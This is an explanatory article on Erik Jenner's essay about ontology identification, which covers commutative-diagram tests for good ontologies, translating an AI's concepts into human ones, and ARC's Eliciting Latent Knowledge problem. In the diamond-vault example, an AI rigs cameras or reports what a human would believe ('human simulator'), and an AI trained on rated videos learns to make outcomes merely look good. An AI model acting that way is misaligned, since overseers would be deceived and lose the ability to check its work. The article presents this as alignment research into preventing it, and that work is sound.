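# Erik Jenner's "Good ontologies induce commutative diagrams" and the problem of ontology identification

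## Matching an AI's concepts to human ones

*Good ontologies induce commutative diagrams* is an essay that Erik Jenner, then a PhD student at the University of California, Berkeley, posted in October 2022 on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems do what people intend. It is about ontology identification, the problem of finding whatever in an AI's model of the world corresponds to the things people care about. Jenner asked what makes a set of concepts good and how to translate correctly from an AI's concepts into human ones. Jenner proposed an answer to the first question but thought an important idea was still missing for answering the second.

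An ontology here is the set of things and quantities that a model of the world represents. This is narrower than the philosophical sense, an account of what exists. A chess player's ontology of the board includes the pieces and squares but not the grain of the wood. Jenner therefore treats an ontology as a map from the full state of the world to a less detailed description of it, and uses "abstraction" to mean the same thing.

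A trained AI need not keep track of the same variables as the people who trained it, because training favours good predictions and many different sets of variables can yield them. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described several ways an AI's variables could differ from human ones. The standard example is physics, where people think in terms of solid objects and liquids while the AI thinks in terms of atoms. They found this example useful but did not expect it to happen. An AI might also skip a level that humans rely on, for instance by forecasting society from regularities in how ideas spread, without representing what any single person believes. They worried most that the AI's internals would simply be a mess, with computations that no human would recognise as concepts. They pointed to the large language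 models of the time, in which they could recognise some of the internal structure but could not make sense of much of the rest.

### Where the problem came from

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) is the first written account of the problem that Christiano and colleagues know of. The paper describes an agent that uses classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a particular temperature. Its programmers defined that goal in terms of the movement of atoms. The agent then switches to quantum mechanics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in the model at all, so it can no longer evaluate its goal. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis and proposed to resolve it with a map, φ, from states of the new ontology to states of the old one. The agent scores a new state by translating it into the old ontology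 and applying the old goal to the result.

De Blanc tried this on a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four cells and wants to stand in the rightmost one, then learns that there are five. A search program looked for the φ that let each model simulate the other as closely as possible, including what the agent would see. In the best of ten runs, φ matched the ends to the ends and split the new middle cell almost evenly between the two old middle cells. The translated goal was still to stand at the right end, which is what most people would want. The agent can see when it has reached the right end, which makes this case easier than those where its sensors don't show whether it has achieved its goal.

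Soares (2015) used the name "Ontology Identification" as a section heading in *The Value Learning Problem*, a technical report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The report credited de Blanc with introducing the problem. Soares imagined a system whose goal is to produce diamond, which its programmers define by counting carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Later the system adopts a nuclear model of physics that contains only protons, neutrons and electrons. It may find no carbon atoms in this model and so become indifferent between nearly all outcomes. Its behaviour would then depend on the tiny probability it still gives to a universe with fundamental carbon atoms hidden somewhere. A chemist would immediately identify nuclei with six protons as the carbon atoms. Soares asked how to build a system that could work this out, and thought the answer needed new ideas.

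Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, gives two reasons why programmers may fail to identify diamond in an AI's model. They may not know what diamond ultimately consists of, or they may know exactly what it consists of but not where to find it in the model. The second problem can arise just because the AI adopts a more efficient way of representing diamonds. According to the article, an AI will probably do this long before it discovers new physical laws.

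Whereas de Blanc and Soares had studied an agent whose worldview changes, Christiano and colleagues asked how a trained model's variables correspond to human ones. Christiano and colleagues reserve "ontology identification" for one part of a larger problem, the case where the AI reasons with a probabilistic model that corresponds in some way to the human one, so the main difficulty is finding the correspondence.

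### The diamond in the vault

The larger problem is Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK), which is the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows, even where humans could not check the answer. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, an AI protects a diamond by operating a vault full of sensors and machinery. Part of the AI, the predictor, takes in camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge which predicted footage looks good, and the AI carries out a sequence that leads to such footage.

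Many of those sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One might end with the burglar gone and the diamond on its pedestal, while another might end with a fake on the pedestal or a camera rigged to show a diamond whatever happens in the room. These outcomes look the same on screen, but the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere in its calculations to predict what a rigged camera would show. This is the sense in which the AI "knows" about the tampering. Christiano and colleagues say they have no formal definition of knowledge and instead look for signs of it, such as a feature of the AI's computation that reliably tracks the fact in question and helps the AI predict well.

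The obvious remedy is to add a second output, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions like "Is the diamond in the room?" People can train it on cases simple enough for them to be confident of the answer, and hope that it stays honest on the harder ones. The trouble is that two very different reporters would pass this training with full marks:

- The **direct translator** reports what the AI knows, put in human concepts. If the predictor keeps a record of what is at each point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond in that record and checks whether the point lies inside the vault.
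- The **human simulator** reports what a human would believe from the same observations. It uses only the footage and the actions, and works out what a person would conclude from them.

Three cases are enough to show the difference.

| What happens | Camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
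| A burglar takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A burglar takes it and rigs the camera | Diamond | No | Yes |

The two reporters differ only in the last row, and human labels cannot help there because the people labelling the footage would also answer "yes". If such a case ends up in the training data, it favours the human simulator, which reproduces the mistake.

Training might not produce the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues say only that it is not obvious which of the two gradient descent, the usual procedure for training neural networks, would find. They reject the training method anyway, because they want one that works in the worst case. To test a method, a "builder" proposes a way of training the reporter, and a "breaker" tries to describe a coherent situation in which it would fail. The situation may be improbable and very simplified. In their standard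 one, the AI and the human both reason with Bayes nets, networks of variables linked by probabilities. Real neural networks are unlikely to be this tidy, but one could conceivably reason this way about some things, so they reject any method that fails in this situation.

The rules also protect the builder somewhat. A failure counts only if the question is straightforward and the AI gives an unambiguously wrong answer despite knowing better, so borderline cases and deep philosophical puzzles don't count. But the builder may use only slightly more computation than it would take to train the AI without a reporter. The rules are this strict because methods that work on human-level AI might break down soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find new ones.

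"Unsolved" is therefore a weaker claim here than it may sound. When ARC invited outside proposals in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, it could describe a situation in which each strategy it had thought of would fail, but it allowed that such situations might never come up in practice. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution is possible.

### Maps and commutative diagrams

Jenner put these questions into a small amount of mathematical notation. A map is a rule that takes each member of one set to a member of the same set or another set. The notation f: X → M means that f takes members of X to members of M. Composing two maps means applying one and then the other. Compositions are read from right to left, so h ∘ f means "first f, then h".

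A twelve-hour clock gives an example. Let f map the true time of day to the hour on the dial. It sends both 10:00 and 22:00 to 10, so it loses the difference between morning and evening. Let T be the map "wait five hours", which acts on true times, and let h be the map "move the hand forward five places", which acts on the dial.

```
    22:00  ---- T: wait five hours ---->  03:00
      |                                     |
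      | f: read the dial                    | f: read the dial
      v                                     v
     10    ---- h: five places on ----->    3
```

Two routes lead from the top left corner to the bottom right. Going across and then down, 22:00 becomes 03:00, which the dial shows as 3. Going down and then across, the dial shows 22:00 as 10, and moving five places on from 10 gives 3. A diagram like this commutes if every route between the same two points gives the same result for every starting value. This one does, so h ∘ f = f ∘ T. The dial loses information, but none that is needed to predict where the hand will be in five hours.

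If the dial is replaced with a display that shows only "a.m." or "p.m.", the diagram cannot commute. Five hours after 02:00 it is still a.m., but five hours after 09:00 it is p.m. Both start from a.m., so no rule for the bottom arrow can give the correct result for both.

Jenner's test of an ontology is a square of this kind, with the world along the top and the model along the bottom. The notation from here on is:

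- **f: X → M**, an ontology, which takes each full state of the world in X to a model state in M
- **T: X → X**, the world dynamics, which takes each state of the world to the next one
- **h: M → M**, the model dynamics, which takes each model state to the next predicted model state
- **τ: M_AI → M_H**, a translation, which takes the AI's model states to the human's model states

De Blanc's corridor example already compared two ways to predict the effect of a step in the five-cell model. One is to predict it in that model directly, and the other is to translate the state into the four-cell model, predict there and translate back. De Blanc wanted the two results to be close. Christiano and colleagues believe that a counterexample like those they found for their own methods would defeat this proposal too, though de Blanc had not claimed that it worked in every case.

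### Why alignment would need a translation

Jenner had set out the motivation earlier the same week in *How are you dealing with ontology identification?*, a question addressed to anyone with a proposal for aligning AI. Take a plan with two steps: learn what humans value, then have the AI optimise for it. The first step produces something like a utility function, a score for each state of affairs, and it scores states as humans conceive of them, so U_H: M_H → ℝ, where ℝ is the real numbers. The AI plans with its own model states and needs a function U_AI: M_AI → ℝ. The two do not fit together until someone supplies a translation, and then

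U_AI = U_H ∘ τ.

This is de Blanc's move again, with the AI's ontology in place of the new one and the human's in place of the old.

Jenner also argued that a plan can contain a translation that nobody chose. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate an AI's behaviour and the AI learns to get high ratings. If they rate videos of what it did, the learned score applies directly to videos, and the system contains no explicit τ. But the score behaves as if τ were the map from a video to what a person watching it thinks is happening. That map is the human simulator, and an AI that optimises for the score produces results that look good on video. In Jenner's view, a perfect science of human irrationality would not fix this by itself, because the true human values it recovered would still be a function of human concepts.

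One commenter replied that a model of human irrationality could include the translation. A person who approves of a doctored video might have good values about the real diamond but act on them in a biased way. Jenner agreed that one can divide the problem this way, but thought that anyone who could solve the translation part should apply that solution directly to ELK and skip modelling irrationality.

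The same commenter also doubted that the problem was worth thinking about explicitly, since machine learning has impossibility theorems that every method must get around, and researchers mostly make progress by ignoring them. Jenner replied that those theorems seem harmless because people have repeatedly seen networks generalise well, and that there was no comparable evidence about translations. The correct translation might turn up by default, but relying on that seemed "very scary" without a better argument. This reply seems right, though the argument from U_H and U_AI establishes only that plans of this two-step kind contain a translation somewhere, not how hard it is to get a good one. Jenner was also less sure how far the argument extends to approaches that rely on corrigibility, an AI's readiness to accept correction, and less on a detailed model of human values.

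*Good ontologies induce commutative diagrams* was a first attempt at the problem. Jenner had only recently started thinking about the subject and wanted feedback before going further, so the essay was presented as early-stage research ideas, with the warning that "half of them might be wrong". Jenner planned to work out what kind of object an ontology is, hoping to learn something about maps between ontologies and eventually use those maps to give "direct translation" a precise meaning. The essay therefore first asks what makes a single ontology f good, then turns to the choice of τ.

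## How to test whether an ontology is good

To test an ontology, Jenner first picks the operation T that the model should mirror, such as the passing of one second, and then the map f. The ontology passes if some h makes the prediction square below commute.

```
   world now  ------- T ------->  next world
       |                              |
       | f                            | f
       v                              v
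   model now  - - - - h - - - ->  next model
```

The model only has to predict its own next state. *Good ontologies induce commutative diagrams* allows a model to predict well by leaving things out, because a model makes no errors about things it does not track. The map f covers both how the world produces the robot's sensor readings and how the robot turns those readings into a model state.

If the square commutes for one step, it commutes for any number of steps. For two steps, h ∘ h ∘ f = h ∘ f ∘ T = f ∘ T ∘ T. So an agent with a good ontology can plan by applying h repeatedly inside its model, and the result will still match the world. If the agent's actions affect what happens, each action has its own T and needs its own h.

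### The exact test

There is no need to search through possible rules h. One exists if and only if, for all world states x and y,

f(x) = f(y) implies f(T(x)) = f(T(y)).

In words, two states of the world that look the same in the model must still look the same one step later.

Suppose h exists and f(x) = f(y). Then f(T(x)) = h(f(x)) = h(f(y)) = f(T(y)), so the condition holds. Conversely, suppose the condition holds. For each model state m that corresponds to at least one world state, define h(m) = f(T(x)), where x is any world state with f(x) = m. The condition guarantees that every choice of x gives the same h(m). If every model state in M corresponds to at least one world state, f and T determine h uniquely, as Jenner pointed out in a February 2023 follow-up post, *Research agenda*.

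Once T is fixed, whether an ontology is good depends only on which world states f merges, and a single bad pair is enough to refute it. The "a.m./p.m." display failed because it merges 02:00 and 09:00. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, some researchers state the condition in terms of pairs of states and others in terms of a map like h. *Bridging State and History Representations* (2024) includes a proof that the two versions are equivalent.

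### A ball in flight

Jenner's opening example is a robot that has to catch a ball. Suppose its model tracks only the ball's height. Two balls are 2 metres up, one rising and the other falling at 5 metres per second. The model represents them identically, but a tenth of a second later one is at 2.45 metres and the other at 1.45. No function h that predicts the next height from the current height alone can be right about both.

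Now add vertical velocity. Ignoring air, a ball at height y with upward velocity v will, after t seconds, have

- height y + vt − ½gt²
- velocity v − gt

where g is about 10 metres per second squared. Both formulas use only y and v, so together they are the map h, and the ontology passes.

For continuous motion like this, the square has to commute for every length of time t. *Characterization of Exact Lumpability for Vector Fields on Smooth Manifolds* (Horstmeyer and Atay, 2016) proved that for smooth systems one can check the rates of change instead. The rate of change of each quantity in the model must depend only on quantities in the model. Height changes at rate v, so a model of height alone fails this test. Adding v to the model is enough, because v itself changes at the constant rate −g.

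A robot that has to run to the right place needs all three dimensions. Jenner considers a model that tracks only the ball's coordinates in the camera image and how fast they are changing. Its predictions are useful but not very good, because the distance to the ball is missing. Adding the distance, or the ball's apparent size as a substitute, makes the predictions perfect if one ignores the effects of air.

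Most useful ontologies pass the test only approximately. For example, to predict the path of a satellite close to the Earth, one can track its position and velocity relative to the Earth and mostly ignore the sun and the other planets. Jenner relied on an intuitive sense of "approximately" and left the choice of an error measure for later.

### Drawing balls from an urn

When chance is involved, h gives a probability for each possible next model state, and two world states that look the same must give the same probabilities. Kemeny and Snell proved this for Markov chains, random processes in which the current state alone fixes the chances of the next. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (Atay, Banisch and colleagues, 2016) illustrates it with a toy model of the weather. One can merge rain and snow into "bad weather" because the chance of sun tomorrow is 1/4 after either, but not sun and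 rain, because the chance of snow is 1/2 after sun and 1/4 after rain.

Jenner's example is an urn of red, green and blue balls, which someone draws one at a time without putting them back. Say there are five of each colour, and five draws have taken place. Suppose the model tracks only the product of the number of blue balls drawn and the number of red balls drawn, and that this product is now 4. At least two histories fit:

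| Drawn so far | Left in the urn | Product if the next ball is blue | If red | If green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blue, 1 red | 1 blue, 4 red, 5 green | 5 (chance 0.1) | 8 (chance 0.4) | 4 (chance 0.5) |
| 2 blue, 2 red, 1 green | 3 blue, 3 red, 4 green | 6 (chance 0.3) | 6 (chance 0.3) | 4 (chance 0.4) |

The product fails the test because two states with the same product, 4, give different chances for the next product. With four blue and one red, the next product is 4, 8 or 5, with chances 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. With two of each, it is 6 or 4, with chances 0.6 and 0.4.

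The count of blue balls drawn passes the test if the model also includes the number of draws. After n draws, b of them blue, the chance that the next ball is blue is (5 − b)/(15 − n), whatever the other colours were. If two blue balls have been drawn, that chance is 3/10 after five draws but 3/13 after two. Jenner lists the blue count as a good model without mentioning the number of draws, presumably because the time step supplies it. The number of blue and red balls together passes under the same condition, and the full history of draws also passes.

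Someone who cares about the product should therefore track more than the product, such as the separate counts of blue and red. Remembering earlier products would also help. If the product has just risen from 3 to 4, the draws must have been four of one colour and one of the other, whereas a rise from 2 to 4 means two of each. Earlier states typically help in this way when the test fails. According to *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026), when the Kemeny–Snell condition fails, the current model state is not enough to predict the next one as well as possible, at least for some starting distributions.

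### Adding and multiplying

Jenner also applies the square to arithmetic, where T is addition or multiplication rather than the passage of time. A computer has finitely many bits, so it can keep only some of the digits of most real numbers, and f is the choice of which digits to keep. Addition and multiplication take two inputs, so f has to act on each input separately. Jenner gave a general rule for such cases in a later post.

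Suppose the model keeps only the second digit after the decimal point. Then 1.20 and 1.30 both become 0. Adding 1.11 to the original numbers gives 2.31 and 2.41, which both become 1. Multiplying them by 1.11 instead gives 1.332 and 1.443, which become 3 and 4.

Addition is not perfect either, because of carrying. The numbers 1.200 and 1.205 both have a 0 in the second decimal place, but adding 1.115 gives 2.315 and 2.320, which have a 1 and a 2 there. If the digits are random, a carry occurs about half the time, so a model that keeps only one digit would often be off by one. Jenner's version keeps eleven digits, from the 1,000th to the 1,010th after the decimal point, so the carry usually changes only the last of them. In the rare worst case, it turns a row of nines into zeros.

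For multiplication, the errors are much worse than an occasional carry. The 1,000th digit of a product depends partly on the 10th digit of one factor and the 990th of the other, partly on the 1st and the 999th, and so on. Only the leading digits of a product depend mainly on the digits in the same positions in the factors. For example, 4,512 × 0.0321 is 144.8352. A model that keeps two leading digits and a power of ten would store 4.5 × 10³ and 3.2 × 10⁻² and get 144. Addition requires the power of ten, because without it the model couldn't determine that 0.0321 barely matters next to 4,512. Computers store floating-point numbers in a similar way, but with powers of two.

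Jenner mentions rounding to two decimal places as an alternative, with the drawback that larger numbers take up more memory. Rounding can also cause large errors in multiplication. For example, 0.004 rounds to 0.00, so multiplying the rounded number by a million gives 0 instead of 4,000.

People usually care more about the first digit of a quantity than the thousandth, which is one possible reason to use floating-point numbers. Jenner suspects that humans evolved this preference because multiplication matters in many parts of our world, which makes leading digits useful for many purposes. The evolutionary part is speculative, but the example shows that choosing the operations can rule out many ontologies before anyone has specified a goal.

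### Why prediction is not enough

Two useless ontologies pass the test perfectly. The empty ontology sends every world state to the same model state, so any two world states look the same now and later. The complete ontology keeps everything, so M is X itself, f changes nothing and h is T. No two different states look the same, so this ontology cannot fail the test.

A definition can easily exclude these two, as Horstmeyer and Atay's definition of a "non-trivial" reduction does. But a robot could also track only the ball's colour. If the colour never changes, the model predicts it perfectly with an h that does nothing, but this doesn't help the robot catch the ball.

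Jenner therefore adds that the ontology must represent the agent's objective. If u(x) is how much the agent likes world state x, there must be a function U on model states with u = U ∘ f. This means f must not map a better world state and a worse one to the same model state. The table applies both requirements to the robot. Positions and velocities are relative to the robot's hand, and air is ignored.

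| What the model tracks | Can it predict itself? | Does it contain whether the robot has caught the ball? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | No |
| The ball's colour | Yes | No |
| Whether the robot has caught the ball | No | Yes |
| Position | No | Yes |
| Position and velocity | Yes | Yes |
| Everything | Yes | Yes |

The robot's goal depends only on whether it has caught the ball, but this fact alone is a poor basis for prediction. A ball about to land in the robot's hand and a ball flying over its head both count as "not caught", but a moment later only the second still will.

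Researchers in other fields have also paired the square with a second condition. Zhang, Luo and Baltieri (2026), in *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, require a model state to determine both the current observation, which may be a reward, and the probabilities of the next model state. They consider this a strong requirement and note that preserving less, such as which policy is best, is often enough. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, observe that merging all states into one passes tests of consistency. They also require the coarser description to improve on some property chosen beforehand, and conclude that no description is best for every choice of property.

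The complete ontology still meets both of Jenner's requirements. To exclude it, Jenner proposes using the smallest ontology that meets them, but isn't sure there is always only one. *Research agenda* still combines a commuting square, a preference for small ontologies, and usefulness for what people care about. Jenner concedes there that the vagueness of the last two hides much of the difficulty.

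The test also has a loophole, because the square puts no limit on how hard f may be to compute. For example, f could map each state of a ball in flight to the spot where the ball will land. That spot stays the same throughout the flight, so the square commutes with an h that does nothing. This ontology is smaller than position and velocity, and it contains what the robot needs to know about the ball if its objective is to be standing at that spot. But computing f takes all the prediction that the model was supposed to do. *Research agenda* has a similar example, which maps every intermediate state of a computer program to the program's final output. A practical definition of a good ontology would therefore also need to limit how hard f is to compute.

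### Finer and coarser ontologies

Predictive accuracy doesn't show how detailed an ontology is, since the empty and complete ontologies both predict perfectly. Jenner instead compares ontologies with each other. An ontology f₁: X → M₁ is finer-grained than f₂: X → M₂ if there is a map τ: M₁ → M₂ such that f₂ = τ ∘ f₁, at least approximately, so one can compute the coarser description from the finer one alone.

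In the urn, the counts of all three colours are finer-grained than the count of blue balls. The number of blue balls drawn and the number left contain the same information, because subtracting either from five gives the other. In *Abstractions as morphisms between (co)algebras*, a post from January 2023, Jenner suggested that it might be better to treat such pairs as a single abstraction. But the blue count and the red count are not comparable, since neither determines the other. "Finer-grained" is therefore only a partial order, which ranks some pairs and not others. Jenner regards this as a fact about ontologies and not a flaw in the framework, since two models can keep track of different things.

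### Wentworth's stricter condition

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, had already proposed a different account of abstraction in *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* (2020), in which an abstraction keeps the information relevant to things far away and discards the rest. Someone who types "4+3" into a computer can predict what will appear on the screen without knowing the voltages in the processor. Someone driving from San Francisco to Los Angeles can plan the Los Angeles part of the trip knowing only which highway they will take and roughly when they will arrive.

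Jenner turned this idea into a diagram with the same f and T. The model must now predict the next state of the world and not just its own next state, so there must be a map g: M → X with g ∘ f = T. Any ontology that meets this condition also passes Jenner's test. Take h = f ∘ g, and then

h ∘ f = f ∘ g ∘ f = f ∘ T.

An ontology f can predict its own next value without determining the full next state. For a ball flying without air resistance, height and vertical velocity predict themselves perfectly, but they do not determine where the ball is horizontally. A map g from f(x) to the full next state T(x) exists if and only if f(x) = f(y) implies T(x) = T(y), so f may merge two states only if T sends them to the same next state. Different states of the ball never lead to the same next state, so f would have to keep everything for g to exist.

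The condition is easier to meet when T destroys information. Suppose someone mixes two equal cups of water, at 20 and 60 degrees, and then refills both cups from the mixture. Both are now at 40 degrees, as they would be if the cups had started at 30 and 50. The average starting temperature is enough to predict both final temperatures, so an ontology that keeps only the average meets the condition. Wentworth's examples work because noise destroys most details over a long distance. *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, a later post, uses the example of a spinning gear. Any small patch is enough to estimate how fast the whole gear is turning, but the rattling of atoms in one patch gives no further information about patches far away.

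The stricter condition excludes the empty ontology without referring to an objective, provided that more than one next state is possible. One can then look for the smallest ontology that passes, which suits the search for natural abstractions, concepts that very different agents would arrive at whatever their goals. Jenner's condition requires only what an agent needs. If a model represents the objective and can predict itself, predicting the rest of the world as well does not improve the agent's plans.

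Jenner thought the two conditions might be connected. If natural abstractions exist, it should be possible to prove that the ontologies suited to many plausible objectives also meet the stricter condition, but Jenner did not have a proof. The weaker condition seems the better starting point when choosing an ontology for one particular agent, because the stricter one can force a model to include details irrelevant to the agent's objective.

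Jenner credited Wentworth with clarifying the comparison in conversation, but was not sure Wentworth would agree with all of it. The diagram leaves out some of what Wentworth wrote in 2020. Wentworth's condition was about probabilities. It required a summary to predict only distant things, averaging over whatever was nearby. It also allowed different parts of the world to have different summaries, whereas the one-line proof needs the same f before and after T.

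## How to choose a translation from the AI's ontology to the human one

Many maps could serve as the translation τ. Even if the AI's model has only four states and the human's has two, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible maps. *Good ontologies induce commutative diagrams* puts all the available maps into one diagram and looks for a part that would single out the direct translator, the map that reports what the AI knows.

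```
 +---- world now  ------ T ------>  next world ----+
 |         |                            |          |
 |         | f_AI                       | f_AI     |
 |         v                            v          |
f_H     AI now  ------- h_AI ----->  next AI      f_H
 |         |                            |          |
 |         | τ                          | τ        |
 |         v                            v          |
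 +---> human now  ----- h_H ----->  next human <---+
```

The upper square is the AI's prediction square, and Jenner assumes that it commutes well. The outer rectangle is the human's, and it commutes only roughly, because people predict the world imperfectly. Jenner wants τ in order to improve on that rectangle, so it would make no sense to require the whole diagram to commute. Jenner instead considers three parts of it:

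1. **The belief condition**, τ ∘ f_AI = f_H. Translating the AI's state gives what the human already believes.
2. **Viteri's condition**, τ ∘ h_AI = h_H ∘ τ. Predicting in the AI's model and then translating gives the same result as translating and then predicting in the human's model.
3. **The forecast condition**, h_H ∘ τ ∘ f_AI = f_H ∘ T. A human who starts from the translated state correctly predicts what they will believe after the next observation.

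The belief condition restates the definition of "finer-grained", so some τ satisfies it whenever the AI's ontology is finer-grained than the human's. That τ is the human simulator, which only outputs what people already believe.

The forecast condition needs f_H on its right-hand side. If τ ∘ f_AI replaced f_H there, the right-hand side would be τ ∘ f_AI ∘ T. For an AI that predicts accurately, f_AI ∘ T = h_AI ∘ f_AI, so this would equal τ ∘ h_AI ∘ f_AI, and the condition would reduce to Viteri's.

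### A toy vault

A toy example of a vault, which is not Jenner's, shows how the conditions differ. The diamond is present or gone, and the picture on the screen is true or faked. A faked picture always shows a diamond. The AI tracks both facts. The human tracks only whether the diamond is present, believes the picture, and expects nothing to change, so h_H leaves the human's state as it is. Whether the diamond is present does stay the same, but a faked picture becomes true again after one step.

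| World now | Human believes now | World one step later | Human believes then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present, true picture | Present | Present, true picture | Present |
| Gone, true picture | Gone | Gone, true picture | Gone |
| Present, faked picture | Present | Present, true picture | Present |
| Gone, faked picture | Present | Gone, true picture | Gone |

The human's own predictions fail only in the last row, where the human expects a diamond and then sees an empty pedestal.

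To meet the belief condition, τ must reproduce the column "Human believes now", and only the human simulator does.

Because h_H changes nothing, Viteri's condition requires τ to give the same answer before and after a step of the AI's model. One step turns "gone, faked" into "gone, true", so τ must give the same answer for both states, and the same goes for the two states in which the diamond is present. The human simulator fails this condition. Four translations satisfy it: the direct translator, one that always answers "present", one that always answers "gone", and one that always gives the wrong answer.

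The forecast condition requires τ to reproduce the column "Human believes then". Only the direct translator does so.

This success depends on the fake wearing off. If the fake lasts forever, the world never changes, the two belief columns are identical, and the forecast condition selects the human simulator. All sixteen translations then satisfy Viteri's condition. The direct translator makes the human's forecasts worse, because a human who has no concept of a faked picture and is told that the diamond is gone expects to see an empty pedestal, but sees a diamond.

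Longer forecasts help expose temporary fakes, but no forecast exposes a permanent one. If a fake lasts ten steps, a ten-step forecast will expose it even if a one-step forecast does not.

Mistakes in h_H, the human's dynamics, can also lead to a bad translation. Suppose a burglar is about to take the diamond in plain view, and the AI knows it. The human expects objects to stay put but will shortly see an empty pedestal. To give the right forecast, a translation must map the AI's current state to "the diamond is gone" while the diamond is still there. The forecast condition favors beliefs that lead to correct predictions, and these beliefs can be false when the human's dynamics are wrong.

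### Viteri's proposal

Scott Viteri's proposal grew out of *REPL's* (2022), which describes agents as read-eval-print loops. A programming console reads a command, evaluates it and prints the result. An agent likewise reads an observation, updates its internal state and outputs an action. In the sequel, *REPL's and ELK*, Viteri applied this to a human and a strong AI acting side by side. He proposed learning a map F from the AI's states to the human's, then giving the AI the human's utility function composed with F, as in Jenner's U_AI = U_H ∘ τ.

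Viteri assumed that one can't look inside a state to see what it means, so one has to match concepts by how they change. Given two unlabelled graphs of the same shape, one can often tell from the arrows alone which nodes correspond. Training would therefore minimise the distance between the results of the two routes from an AI state to a predicted human state, plus the difference in utility between those results. But the backwards translator in the toy vault swaps "present" and "gone" while leaving every arrow in place, so one can't tell from the arrows which is which.

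In Viteri's version, unlike Jenner's simplified diagram, the human and the AI each also take in an observation of the same world state when they update their own states. In the toy vault, the effect of these observations depends on how much the human trusts the screen. They would rule out the translator that always says "present", provided that the human changes their mind on seeing an empty pedestal. But if the human always believes the latest picture, F has to reproduce the picture, which makes it the human simulator.

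Jenner objected that τ can "simulate" a world that is easy to predict under the human model but has nothing to do with the real one. Commenters on Viteri's post had the more practical worry that the method requires specifying "the state according to the human" from the start, and requires a human to make predictions from a translated AI state. Nobody knows how to write down such a state for a real person, so one would have to train a network to imitate a human who could read it.

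Viteri replied by describing an experiment already running in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The simulated human saw the majority value in each 5×5 block, and the AI saw the majority value in each 3×3 block. Once F was learned, Viteri would check whether the AI could use it to suggest beliefs that help the human predict its own future observations, which is essentially the forecast condition.

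### Imitative generalization

Jenner called the forecast condition basically equivalent to imitative generalization, a method Paul Christiano had proposed for getting answers to questions that people cannot label themselves. Jenner noticed the match only after writing the diagram down.

Suppose every husky in a set of labelled photographs stands on snow, while some in a second, unlabelled set stand on grass. A network may learn that white pixels at the bottom mean "husky". This rule fits the labelled photographs as well as the correct one does, but people would find it much less plausible. Imitative generalization uses that judgement:

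1. Search for the instructions z that maximise log P(z) + Σ log P(label | photo, z), summed over the labelled photographs. People judge both how plausible z is in itself and how likely each label is given z, and models trained to imitate these judgements make the search affordable.
2. Give the best z to people and have them label the second set.
3. Train a model on those labels.

The best z might be a description of a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. For harder subjects the text could become impossibly long, so z could instead be a neural network with notes on what its parts do. However, the notes may be wrong. For example, labelling a snow detector "husky detector" would not make z perform worse on the first set of photographs. The hope is that people would reject the label when they saw that ears, tail and fur don't affect the result.

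In the vault example, z is a change to the human's model of the world, and the score measures how well people with that change predict the rest of the video. Christiano and colleagues considered this because the more obvious remedy is to have AI assistants do science and teach people the results, and that might take far more computation than gradient descent needs to acquire the same knowledge.

Jenner's diagram holds people's dynamics, h_H, fixed and has nothing corresponding to the plausibility of z, and both could matter. If people can revise their dynamics, they can learn what burglars do, and τ no longer has to report the theft early. They can also learn that pictures may be fakes, so hearing "gone, and the picture is faked" no longer spoils their forecasts. But if the fake is permanent, "present, and the picture is true" leads to the same forecasts. People could then choose between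 the two only by judging their plausibility, and they might well prefer the false one.

Christiano and colleagues' objection goes further. They hoped that the search would add to the human model, for example by explaining how transistors behave, while preserving the meaning of variables like "diamond" and "robber". But in the worst case, the model that predicts best contains none of those variables, and it is unclear how people could use it to answer questions about anything except the observations. The toy vault fails for a related reason. The score counts only predictions of what people will see, so "present" can come to mean "the picture shows a diamond" without making the score worse.

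Christiano and colleagues did not think this made the problem hopeless. They compared it to aliens giving us the code of a simulation that contains our universe. Once people found the correct correspondence between the code and everyday objects, it might seem obvious to them. But Christiano and colleagues wanted a description of how people would recognise the correct correspondence for any model, and they did not have one.

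A commenter asked Jenner why the diagram would not produce a better AI model. Jenner answered that the AI model was already assumed to be good and only τ had to be found. For why the diagram does not solve the worst case, Jenner referred to the ELK report. Jenner saw the other possible subdiagrams as variations on these three and doubted that any simple extension would define the direct translator, because "some important structure is still missing".

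All three conditions concern only which output τ gives for each input, so further conditions could concern how τ computes that output. Christiano and colleagues also tried to penalise the human simulator for how it computes its answers. A penalty on complexity fails if the AI's model is large enough, because the direct translator may become more complex as that model grows, while the simulator's complexity grows only with the human's model. A penalty on computing time is harder to defeat, because the direct translator can reuse inferences the AI has already made, whereas the simulator has to work out what a human would conclude. This penalty could still fail if the training questions are easy for the simulator, but Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a clever choice of questions would make it work.

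### When must a translation exist?

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, approached translation from the other end. They asked what a concept must be like for a translation to exist whatever the other party's model looks like. Their two agents, Alice and Bob, each explain observations with latent variables, quantities in a model that nobody observes directly. Two assumptions apply to both agents:

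- **Agreement on observables:** they assign the same probabilities to two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂.
- **Mediation:** given an agent's latent variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the latent explains everything they have in common.

Alice's latent is **natural** if it also satisfies **redundancy**, which means that X₁ and X₂ are each enough on their own to determine it. For example, the temperature of a gas at equilibrium can be determined almost exactly from either of two well-separated chunks of the gas, and the chunks are almost independent given the temperature.

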